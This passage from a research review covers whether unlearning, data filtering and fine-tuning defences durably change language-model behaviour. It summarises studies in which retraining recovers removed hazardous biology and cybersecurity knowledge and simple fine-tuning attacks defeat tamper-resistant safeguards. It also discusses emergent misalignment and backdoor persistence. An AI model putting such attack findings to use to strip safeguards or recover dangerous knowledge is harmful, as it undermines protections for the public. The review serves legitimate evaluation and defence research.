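For the birthdays, they also trained a control model on T that had never seen any of the facts. Its best score on V was 31.2%. Guessing would give about 25%, but this was the best result from several learning rates and lengths of training, and choosing the best could add a few points by luck. If the original model answered nearly all the birthday questions correctly, a recovery rate below 35% means a score below about 35%, hardly better than the control model's. By this test, two of the three methods removed most of what fine-tuning had added.

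An earlier version of the paper reported that retraining recovered the birthdays too. A reviewer asked about duplicate names, and some names did appear more than once with different birthdays. When Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, the results for gradient difference and wrong answers changed, which showed that this small flaw in the data had made removed facts look hidden.

The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to undo, but they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts. They recommend testing unlearning methods on knowledge from pretraining, because a method may look more thorough than it is when tested on invented facts that were added by fine-tuning.

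A low recovery rate does not prove that the facts were removed, because an unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that training on T uncovers T and leaves V hidden. To test for this problem, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew contained hidden facts. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by training only the second half, so the weights that held the facts did not change. They also trained it to keep answering questions about other people's birthdays, so the unlearning had to hide specific facts rather than the whole subject. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The test can therefore find some knowledge that was hidden fact by fact, although this case was artificial.

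The method has other limits. It takes more work than an ordinary test because somebody has to retrain the model many times. It also needs facts that are hard to infer from one another, so it cannot test whether a model has lost a skill such as programming. And safety may not require complete removal if the knowledge is hard enough to reach.

### The wrapper account

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for why training on some facts would bring back others. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, they argue that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a "wrapper", a small transformation that changes how the model uses those abilities.

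In one experiment, researchers built a small network to count how often a certain letter occurred in a string, then fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In the fine-tuning data, the count of the new letter always differed from the count of the old one by the same amount. If the difference was 3, for example, the network could get every answer right by counting the old letter and adding 3. It would then seem to have replaced its old ability while still relying on it.

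Jain and colleagues found that such wrappers often occupied a very small part of a network. Deleting a few weights or neurons could make a model perform its original task again. A few steps of training on the original kind of data also restored the ability. The deletions are better evidence that the ability had survived, because removing a few weights is unlikely to teach a network to count, whereas any training might teach it something new. They also report supporting results from language models trained on simple children's stories.

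If unlearning adds a wrapper that blocks answers on a whole subject, then training on the facts in T could remove the wrapper and also uncover those in V. This fits Deeb and Roger's results for facts from pretraining. It would also explain why training a sleeper agent to stop talking like a pirate restored its backdoor.

However, the account describes a common outcome of one kind of training, not a limit on what training can do. Jain and colleagues studied fine-tuning with learning rates often ten to a thousand times lower than in pretraining. They found wrappers mainly where a model could do well on the new data by adapting an old ability, as the counting network could. A model that gained nothing from keeping the old ability might lose it. Most of their evidence also comes from small networks and artificial tasks, so the account is a plausible but unproven explanation of failed unlearning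 in large models.

### Models that do not relearn because they are broken

Slow recovery does not always mean that knowledge was removed, even if quick recovery suggests that it was only hidden. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) show this in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. They applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B, using WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, and then retrained eleven of the resulting models with the same limited amount of training.

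They also measured how each method had changed the model internally. For a given collection of text, they calculated how sensitive the model's prediction error was to each of a large set of weights, and compared the results before and after unlearning. They did this for the target material, for related material that the model should keep, and for general text from Wikipedia. The eleven models fell into three groups:

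| Effect of unlearning on the model | Methods | Accuracy regained, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly any change | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Large change on the target, little on general text | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Large change on general text too | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 0.0 to 1.2 |

In the last column, the first and third groups appear to resist relearning because of what the removal step did to them. The models in the first group had lost almost nothing, so there was nothing to regain. Those in the third group failed to relearn biology because they had lost most of their abilities. Their accuracy on the target questions was no better than guessing, their general accuracy had also fallen sharply, and their perplexity on general text had risen by a factor of a hundred or more.

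By contrast, RMU barely affected the model on general text, and the model regained 27.4 points. By a rough calculation from the published percentages, this is about as much as it had lost.

Ataee and Triantafillou's model regained almost nothing after unlearning with gradient difference, yet in Deeb and Roger's experiments most of the knowledge came back after the same method. This is probably partly because Deeb and Roger applied it less strongly. Their main results come from models that had kept at least 95% of their accuracy on the retain set, whereas Ataee and Triantafillou's model was badly damaged. Damage doesn't always prevent recovery, though. Deeb and Roger often restored forgotten facts even when the unlearning had made no attempt to protect other abilities, so more retraining might have restored some of the collapsed models too. Either way, resistance to relearning means little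 unless the model can still do other things.

### Comparing methods from the same starting point

Unlearning methods also differ in how far they lower accuracy, which distorts comparisons of how much accuracy retraining restores. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, when they added a new component to an existing unlearning method. They used Deeb and Roger's division into T and V, and measured accuracy as the model's average probability for the correct option. On cybersecurity questions, retraining raised the existing method's score from 20.2% to 37.2%, a gain of 17.0 points. With the new component, the score started higher, at 25.9%, and rose 5.7 points to 31.6%.

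The gain had shrunk by 11.3 points, but half of this was due to the higher starting score. The score after retraining, which shows how much a user could get out of the model, had improved by only 5.6 points. Xiao and colleagues therefore saved both models throughout unlearning, retrained every saved copy, and compared copies that had started from nearly the same accuracy:

| Questions | Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
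|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Existing | 23.6% | 38.9% |
| Cybersecurity | With new component | 23.9% | 32.6% |
| Biology | Existing | 23.2% | 29.6% |
| Biology | With new component | 22.8% | 25.4% |

The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology. The new component still had an advantage in the fairer comparison, and the models' prediction error on Wikipedia text stayed within 0.1% of the original's. After plain gradient ascent, retraining on the same biology facts had raised the biology score to 69.0%, above the original 64.0%. With the new component, the score stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing.

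The researchers' explanation concerns the lists of numbers that the model produces internally for the forget set. These vary mostly along a few directions, which many texts share. Ordinary unlearning changes the model mainly along these shared directions, and retraining often reverses more than 90% of that change. Under simplifying assumptions, Xiao and colleagues derive that the share of a change that n steps of retraining reverse is about

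1 − exp(−c σ² n)

where σ² is the variance along the direction in question and c is a constant. If a direction has a hundredth of the variance, reversing the same share of the change takes a hundred times as many steps. The new component therefore steers unlearning towards directions with little variance.

This result is the best sign so far that unlearning can do more than hide facts learned in pretraining, but the explanation for it is a reason for caution. According to Xiao and colleagues, the low-variance directions mostly encode details specific to each text, so retraining on some facts gives little guidance about others. This is close to the case in which Deeb and Roger expect their test to fail, where a method hides each fact separately. The low scores after retraining could mean that the facts are gone or that T no longer helps to uncover V. A stronger attack, which trained the model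 to reproduce the original model's internal numbers on T, raised accuracy on V to only 28.7% for cybersecurity and 28.0% for biology. But this attack also relied on T to uncover V, so it does not distinguish between the two explanations.

### The speed of return depends on the method

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, measured recovery at several points during retraining. They compared gradient ascent with their own method, LOCUS, which first looks for the parts of the network that matter most to the target knowledge. It then changes only some of the weights there, avoiding directions that seem important for other abilities. Qwen3-8B originally answered 64.8% of the biology questions in WMDP correctly. After unlearning, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter on 100 examples from the same field:

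| Training steps | Gradient ascent | LOCUS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9% | 37.8% |
| 10 | 52.4% | 40.1% |
| 25 | 61.0% | 44.5% |
| 50 | 63.8% | 51.2% |
| 100 | 64.5% | 58.4% |

After gradient ascent, the model regained 85% of its lost accuracy in 25 steps. After LOCUS, it regained only 25% in the same number of steps, but 76% after 100. If the test had stopped at 25 steps, LOCUS could have looked like a lasting solution. Das and Roy say that it delays recovery but does not prevent it.

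The two models started with almost the same accuracy and received the same retraining, so the difference in speed must come from how they had unlearned. That comparison doesn't need a control model, but showing that the recovered knowledge had been in the weights all along would, and the table has none. The 100 training examples were separate from the test questions, but the study doesn't report a check that they were independent. Deeb and Roger found near-duplicates among WMDP's cybersecurity questions, and kept only 785 of the 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity after aggressive filtering. Hidden knowledge is still the most likely explanation for most of the rise in accuracy, because 25 steps on 100 examples are unlikely to teach a model that much biology from nothing.

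### What can be inferred from a return

People draw at least three conclusions when unlearned knowledge comes back. One is that a trace of it must have remained. This is often true, but showing it requires a control model or an equivalent design, because a model can also quickly learn something it never knew.

This effect can be large in image classifiers. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, took classifiers that had unlearned one of ten kinds of picture and tried to restore it by retraining only the last layer. Instead of pictures, they used randomly generated inputs to that layer, picking those the classifier was least sure how to label and labelling them as the missing kind. They did the same to control models that had been trained from scratch without that kind. On average, the controls went from recognising no pictures of that kind to recognising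 32.7% of them.

The control models had no knowledge of the tenth kind to retain. They had learned features for telling the other nine kinds apart, and these features were also of some use for the tenth. After two of the unlearning methods, recovery was almost the same as in the controls, at 32.0% and 33.2%. Without the controls, both methods would have seemed to leave a substantial trace. After two other methods, recovery exceeded 95%, which is much better evidence that something remained. Dehghani and colleagues therefore treat only recovery beyond the control model's as a sign of a specific trace.

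For language models, the birthday experiment had a control of this kind. A control for facts learned in pretraining would require pretraining the model again without them. Testing on V instead takes less compute, but it is only as reliable as the assumption that T reveals nothing about V.

The return of removed knowledge after retraining does not show that the behaviour never changed, whatever control model is used for comparison. What a model does is different from what its weights contain. Gradient ascent lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the biology questions from 64.8% to 38.9%, which is a change in behaviour even if the weights still contained all the knowledge. Among the models that Ataee and Triantafillou retrained, those that had hardly changed showed no return, because they had lost almost nothing that retraining could restore. A return therefore requires an earlier change, and it calls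 into question how long that change will last under further training.

A change that 25 steps of training can mostly reverse offers little protection if anyone can download the model's weights. If a company keeps the weights private, users cannot retrain the model, but they may still find a prompt that brings out hidden knowledge.

Nor do these experiments show that the knowledge cannot be removed. When knowledge comes back, it means that one method failed to remove it, or at least failed to keep it out. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers left most facts from pretraining recoverable but seem to have removed most of the invented birthdays. The biology facts that came back completely after gradient ascent hardly came back after the method of Xiao and colleagues. Even if that method turns out only to hide facts more thoroughly, this would show that some methods fall much further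 short than others, not that every possible method must fail.

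## Experiments that try a different intervention

A behaviour that survives one kind of training may still change under another, just as glasses can correct poor sight that is entirely genetic. Several teams have tested this by trying different interventions, either to remove an unwanted behaviour or to break a safeguard.

### Starting from fresh weights

Unlearned knowledge may come back because the unlearning training had the wrong target, or because it started from weights that already held the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found a way to separate these explanations. They pretrained a small model of 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, aiming to remove its knowledge of Korean afterwards. They also pretrained a control model of the same design on the English alone.

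The researchers trained the bilingual model to give the same probabilities as the control model on both languages, until almost no difference remained. The bilingual model then behaved as if it had never seen Korean, which is a perfect result by the usual standard. But when they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the control model learned it, at every learning rate they tried.

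They also trained a second network, with random starting weights, to imitate the control model. It ended up behaving the same way as the first imitator but relearned Korean more slowly, at about the same rate as the control model. Both imitators had the same target, so the difference must have come from their starting weights. A similar experiment, which kept addition and subtraction but removed multiplication and division, had the same outcome.

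A developer who already had such a control model would use it, so Lee and colleagues tried distilling models that had gone through ordinary unlearning methods, including gradient difference and RMU. In each case, they trained a fresh network to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The fresh networks relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than the models they had imitated, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model pretrained without it. Presumably an unlearned model's outputs show little of the skill that remains in its weights, so the fresh network picks up little of it.

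The result depends on how well the first unlearning worked. The weakest case was RMU on arithmetic, which had left the original model with 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to remove. The corresponding figures were 80% and 1.3% for a method that trains the model to spread its probability evenly over possible answers.

Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights, θ, only partly:

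θ′ = (1 − α) θ + α β N

Here N is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets how much of the old model to discard. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = 1 and β = 1 the network is fully reset to random weights. The damaged model was then trained on the undamaged one's outputs, usually until it had regained 95% of its performance on what it should keep. Larger values of α made relearning slower, but the model needed more training to recover. For Korean, α = 0.2 helped noticeably, whereas arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one pretrained again on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60% to 80% as much compute. The method still takes considerably more compute than ordinary fine-tuning.

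The evidence is weaker for larger models. On Gemma-2-2B, Lee and colleagues used α = 0.25 to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests. Relearning became slower, but scores on general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods balanced slower relearning against general knowledge about as well. They suspect they repaired the model too little, since the repair used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

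### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

A developer who can afford to pretrain a model again can first remove the relevant documents from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by filtering out documents on biology that might help someone make a weapon. They pretrained several models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some on the full data and some on the filtered data.

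The strong filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a final stage that used more specialised text. A weaker version used a small language model to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged in the final stage, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

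Always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, so a model can get many of them right without the knowledge being tested. The researchers therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second test, in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this test, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

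The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles disabled one of those added safeguards, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. The same articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the biology.

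Filtering resisted fine-tuning, which unlearning had mostly failed to do. This is probably because an attacker has to teach a filtered model the facts, rather than uncover facts it already has.

This durability makes attacks harder but not impossible. The unfiltered model had the same design and learned the biology during pretraining, so a network of this kind can learn it from enough text. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very much. Their attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power, because producing the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000.

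The protection also has several gaps:

- The filtered models could use dangerous information that somebody put in the prompt. When the prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper, they answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful abstract.
- Direct manipulation of the models' internal numbers was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice test, though not on the other one.
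- Filtering may not work for propensities, such as a tendency to write toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had pretrained on data filtered for harmful content, and these did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a model can be toxic without precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering is much better suited to the biology questions than to refusals or biases.

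### Repairing a broad fault with a little good data

Fine-tuning can easily suppress at least one undesirable propensity, emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start recommending crimes to people who ask how to make money.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced this fault in GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then fine-tuned the faulty model on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, it gave malicious answers to 0.1% of their test questions, a figure that reflected one ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning the faulty model on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

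The researchers also suppressed the fault without further training. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal numbers down into many recurring patterns, called features. One feature was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the faulty models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Adjusting single features raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62% in normal models, and lowered it close to the normal level in misaligned ones. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, showed more generally that giving a fine-tuned model the internal states of its earlier version can reverse trained behaviour.

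Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including bad ones, and that training on bad answers strengthens a bad character, which a little good data could then weaken. On this account, the repair is easy because the model can return to its old behaviour. Its success therefore doesn't show that a behaviour present since pretraining would be as easy to remove. They limit their claim to this type of misalignment. They also found that some bad behaviours had not quite returned to their original level after 180 steps, and that the model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code.

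Stopping fine-tuning earlier may prevent broad misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the models it tested learned their narrow task before they became broadly misaligned. One model was misaligned after 40 steps of training on insecure code, but at step 8 it already performed the coding task well and was still aligned. For other models, training had to stop at 75% to 87% of their progress on the task to avoid misalignment.

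### Whether the repair lasts

A repaired model may still misbehave in situations that resemble the bad training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After the full 10,000, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions. When the same questions came with an instruction to write the answer as a piece of text in Python, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the instruction. GPT-4o without any of this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers.

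With eight questions, 100 answers to each and three seeds, the remaining 0.41% would be about ten answers out of 2,400, and most of the misalignment was in two of the questions. The repair therefore removed nearly all the misalignment, even in the context where it was strongest. Training on good answers to prompts in the coding format would be an obvious way to try to remove the rest, for the same reason that training on triggered prompts should work against a backdoor.

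Mixing good and bad data in a single round of training left much more behind:

| Training of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, usual questions | Misaligned answers, with coding instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversation, mixed | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good conversation, mixed | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | near 0% | 0.41% |

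All three models would have passed a test that used only the ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues' test also found no misalignment when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the internal feature for questionable characters was already more active. Measuring internal features may therefore reveal a fault that the usual questions miss.

A repair could also be called lasting if it protects the model from becoming misaligned again. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Emergent Mirage* by training Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, forty good examples seemed enough to realign the model and keep it aligned through the second round of bad advice.

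However, the researchers noticed that the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the repaired model again, and they report that the apparent rapid realignment also largely disappeared. The seemingly lasting protection had depended on answer length, a superficial feature of the data. The experiments used one model and mostly one subject, so they do not refute the finding that GPT-4o could be repaired quickly. But they are a good reason to check whether two datasets differ in anything besides the quality of their advice.

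### Retesting safeguards that seemed durable

Small changes to a test can also make a safeguard's resistance disappear. RepNoise, a 2024 defence, trains a model so that its internal numbers for harmful questions resemble random noise. Its developers reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the test with the same model, data, code and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples, which the original code had always presented in the same order. They ran the attack with five seeds and found that changing the seed alone could make the defence fail. The same was true of TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues had presented as the first method to withstand rigorous attacks of this kind.

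Other small changes weakened the defences considerably. Qi and colleagues ran the same training with different software, slightly altered the training settings, and changed the format of the test prompts. They used only kinds of attack that, according to the original papers, the defences could resist.

Deeb and Roger retested RepNoise with their method of retraining a model on some facts and testing it on others. They tried a wider range of learning rates and training lengths than they had used for unlearning methods. With the best settings, the protected model reached about the same accuracy as the original model after the same retraining. RepNoise's developers had already noted that high learning rates could defeat it, so its failure outside the range they had tested is not surprising.

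In both cases the model's behaviour was harder to change but could still be changed, with less effort than the original tests suggested. Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may still make attacks harder in some cases. They compare a well-stated claim about a defence to the rating of a safe. A "TL-15" safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't cover longer attacks or better tools.

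Later work has continued in the same direction. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) concludes that simple attacks can defeat such defenses. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that a safeguard that resists fine-tuning may still offer incomplete protection, since someone running a model on their own computer can manipulate its prompts or internal numbers with fewer resources and without training.

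*Deep Ignorance* tested its filtered models with four main fine-tuning attacks, two on all the weights and two with LoRA, but used only one learning rate. O'Brien and colleagues say they tried their best to make the attacks strong, but that other attacks would probably extract more. But a better learning rate cannot uncover facts that a model never learned, so a search over learning rates is less of a threat to filtering than it was to RepNoise.

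### When more training makes change harder

Some changes to a model do make later training less successful. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. The base model kept improving as it saw more text. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following them than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on some tests of general ability. Its overall performance after fine-tuning was about the same as that of a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

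The researchers pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million weights for different lengths of time, then added the same amount of random noise to their weights. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Overtrained models were therefore "harder to fine-tune" because it was harder to teach them something new without harming what they already knew, not because their weights had become stiff.

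The researchers explain this with a simple linear network that learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Learning a pattern of strength σ reduces the network's error by σ², but it also gives later noise something more to damage. In the idealised case, once someone has added noise, learning the extra pattern changes the error by

2dγ²σ − σ²

where d is the number of inputs and γ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5. A strong pattern with σ = 2 then lowers the error by 3, so it is well worth learning. A weak one with σ = 0.1 raises it by 0.04. Since the weak patterns come last, there is a point after which more pretraining makes the disturbed network worse.

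Springer and colleagues prove that this deterioration is inevitable when their linear network is fine-tuned on a sufficiently different task with nothing restraining the weights. The result concerns performance on the original task after fine-tuning, and does not imply that the network cannot learn the new one. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delays the damage, but the network then learns the new task less well. Lower learning rates involved a similar compromise in the experiments with language models, although tuning the rate avoided the problem in some cases.

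Overtraining thus means that a developer who changes a model's behaviour either loses more of its other abilities or gets a weaker change. How widely this applies is uncertain. The researchers did not see it in OLMo-7B pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, though it might appear with more pretraining.

Sensitivity could also help explain why Ji and colleagues saw fine-tuned behaviour disappear faster in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. If the same training disturbs these versions more, it may destroy recently learned behaviour sooner, even if they have no tendency to return to their pretrained behaviour. This is a guess, because Springer and colleagues mainly measured damage to pretrained abilities.

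Loss of plasticity is closer to real stiffness. A network that learns a long series of tasks can gradually become worse at learning new ones. According to Rao and colleagues, Dohare and colleagues (2024) showed that this is pervasive in continual learning, where the tasks change during training. Researchers have linked it to growing weights and to "dormant" units, which hardly respond to any input.

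A network can keep losing plasticity, its ability to learn new things, if training continues in the usual way. Dohare and colleagues proposed a remedy called continual backpropagation, which resets some of the network to random values during training. Other researchers have tried changing the network's design or restraining its weights. The loss is therefore a limit on ordinary continued training, and a different method can at least reduce it. Most of the evidence comes from small networks or reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much plasticity a large language model loses over its few rounds of fine-tuning.

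## How to measure malleability, and what each measurement allows one to infer

Most studies of resistant behaviour try a few interventions and report whether the behaviour survived. Their results are hard to compare because the studies differ in the kind and amount of training and in how much damage the researchers tolerated.

### The response curve

For a single intervention, a response curve works much like a norm of reaction, with doses in place of environments. To measure malleability, researchers need to combine the curves of several interventions. The combined curve gives the largest change in a behaviour's rate that any intervention in a named set achieves at cost c or less, while other abilities stay above a stated floor:

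M(c) = max |B(i) − B₀|, over all interventions i in the set with cost(i) ≤ c and A(i) ≥ a

B₀ is the rate of the behaviour before intervention i, and B(i) is the rate after it. A(i) is the model's score on tests of its other abilities, and a is the floor for that score. Each combination of method, settings and amount of training counts as a separate intervention.

As an invented example, suppose a model flatters its users in 60% of test conversations. Its developers try three ways of reducing this, and require the model to keep at least 95% of its score on general tests:

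| Method | Training examples | Conversations with flattery | General score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100 | 55% | 99% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1,000 | 40% | 98% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10,000 | 35% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning at a high learning rate | 1,000 | 5% | 70% |
| Training on pairs of good and bad answers | 1,000 | 48% | 98% |
| Training on pairs of good and bad answers | 10,000 | 12% | 97% |

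The largest change was 5 percentage points with 100 examples, 20 with 1,000, and 48 with 10,000. The high learning rate reduced flattery by 55 points, but this doesn't count because the model lost too much of its general ability. Developers who had tried only ordinary fine-tuning would have seen the flattery rate level off at around 35%, and might have concluded that the rest was permanent.

The curve never falls as c rises, because any change achievable within a small budget is also achievable within a larger one. The formula does not distinguish increases from decreases, but a behaviour may be easier to strengthen than to weaken, as GPT-2's preference between sentence forms was. Separate curves for increases and decreases are therefore often better.

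### Choices that shape the curve

Adding an intervention to the set can raise the curve but cannot lower it, so a measured curve is a minimum for any larger set. The range of settings matters as much as the list of methods, since a learning rate three times higher removed some backdoors more than ten times faster. *TamperBench* (2026) tests how well 21 open-weight models resist attempts to remove their safeguards, and tries 40 combinations of settings for each attack. The effort counted for an attack should include all 40 trials for the first person to find good settings, but only one for anyone who copies the published settings.

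The unit used to measure the amount of fine-tuning can also change a comparison. O'Brien and colleagues compared fine-tuning attacks from different studies by the number of unique examples, the number of steps, and the number of steps multiplied by the examples in each step. An attack that trains three times on 9,000 examples, eight at a time, uses 9,000 unique examples and 3,375 steps, and the third measure is 27,000. The number of unique examples is the most useful unit when good data is scarce, as it may be for dangerous biology, while the amount of computation is more useful when data is plentiful. Many studies report only the total amount of training, which overstates what an attack needed if it succeeded before training ended.

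The maximum effect across all interventions is the right summary for someone asking whether a change is possible with given resources. An average is more informative for someone who has to pick a method without knowing which is best. *TamperBench* reports both the most harmful result from any attack and the average over malicious attacks, which gives some idea of how long an attacker might have to search. The best of many noisy results is usually partly due to luck, so a maximum tends to overstate the effect. Researchers can correct for this by choosing the best intervention on one set of seeds and test questions and measuring its effect on another.

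Without an ability floor, the highest score can go to a ruined model. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, compared three models on a question about an invented author whose details one of them was supposed to have forgotten. Many unlearning methods try to make the original answer as improbable as possible, so a lower log-likelihood counts as better:

| Model | Answer | Log-likelihood |
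|---|---|---|
| Original | Names the right book | −0.0074 |
| Retrained without the author | Names a made-up book | −0.9984 |
| Collapsed | Repeats the word "keen" | −1.5005 |

The collapsed model scored best, ahead of the retrained model that unlearning is supposed to imitate.

Results also depend on how much loss of retained performance the floor allows. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same attempt to restore the knowledge. Unlearning was robust until the model's prediction error on retained material had risen by 0.1%, but the attack could usually reverse any unlearning after that point. The paper gives this as the reason Deeb and Roger, who allowed a 5% loss, found that nearly all the knowledge could be restored. The comparison is rough because Deeb and Roger's limit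 was on accuracy, not prediction error, but it suggests that researchers should report the curve for more than one floor.

Some methods enforce the floor during training. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) minimises a measure of what the model still remembers while keeping its prediction error on retained text below a limit ε. This is nearly the same problem as finding one point on the response curve. The method first repairs damage to the retained abilities, then takes a small step towards forgetting. It protects those abilities more strongly whenever the error exceeds the limit.

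Toufikuzzaman and colleagues repeated most of their experiments with five seeds. Repetition is necessary because a change smaller than the usual difference between seeds may be due to chance. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) planned to treat two models as equivalent if their answers differed by less than 0.03 on a measure of distance between probabilities. But models with the same training history and different seeds were at least 0.040 apart on average, so even they would have counted as different.

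Finally, a model may show a behaviour rarely on familiar questions but often on others, as did the models that gave misaligned answers only when asked to write in Python. B(i) should therefore cover prompts that differ from the training data. Researchers can measure how long a change lasts by training the model further by a stated amount and calculating what share of the change remains. In Das and Roy's experiment, after 50 steps of retraining, half of the drop in biology accuracy caused by LOCUS remained, but only 4% of the drop caused by gradient ascent.

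### Curves for six safeguards

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, measured something close to response curves for safeguards against harmful fine-tuning. They built six safeguards into each of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They trained the models on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, testing harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each run. For comparison, they trained an undefended copy of each model in the same way.

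All 72 runs with safeguards ended with a more harmful model than they had started with. The average increase was 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1, at the highest learning rate, the six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528. Other results at the same learning rate varied more:

| Safeguard and model | Harmfulness at the end | General ability before training | General ability at the end |
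|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The protected Llama-2 became harmful while its general ability improved, so the attack would count under almost any floor. Qwen3 with VAA also became more harmful, but its ability fell close to the level of guessing on four-option questions. An attacker who wanted a useful model would have had to stop earlier, and its final harmfulness would not count towards M(c) under a reasonable floor.

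VAA protected Zephyr throughout the attack at all three learning rates. However, it lowered the model's general ability, which was 0.664 before the attack without the defence. Zloczower and colleagues also point out that the attack made only three passes through the data, so a longer one might succeed.

Each run used one seed, so small differences between safeguards may be due to chance. The early parts of the curves probably overstate how much training an attacker needs, because the learning rate rose from zero over the first 337 steps of a run planned for 3,375. An attacker who planned to take only 300 steps would raise it much sooner. A proper response curve needs a separate run for each training budget, with settings that suit that budget.

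### The savings ratio

The response curve measures how far a behaviour can move. Measuring whether an earlier behaviour has left a trace requires a different quantity, the savings ratio:

savings = 1 − (cost to relearn / cost for a control model to learn)

Here the control model never had the knowledge or behaviour, and both models train until they reach the same level. The savings are zero if both need the same amount of training, and close to 100% if the first model needs hardly any.

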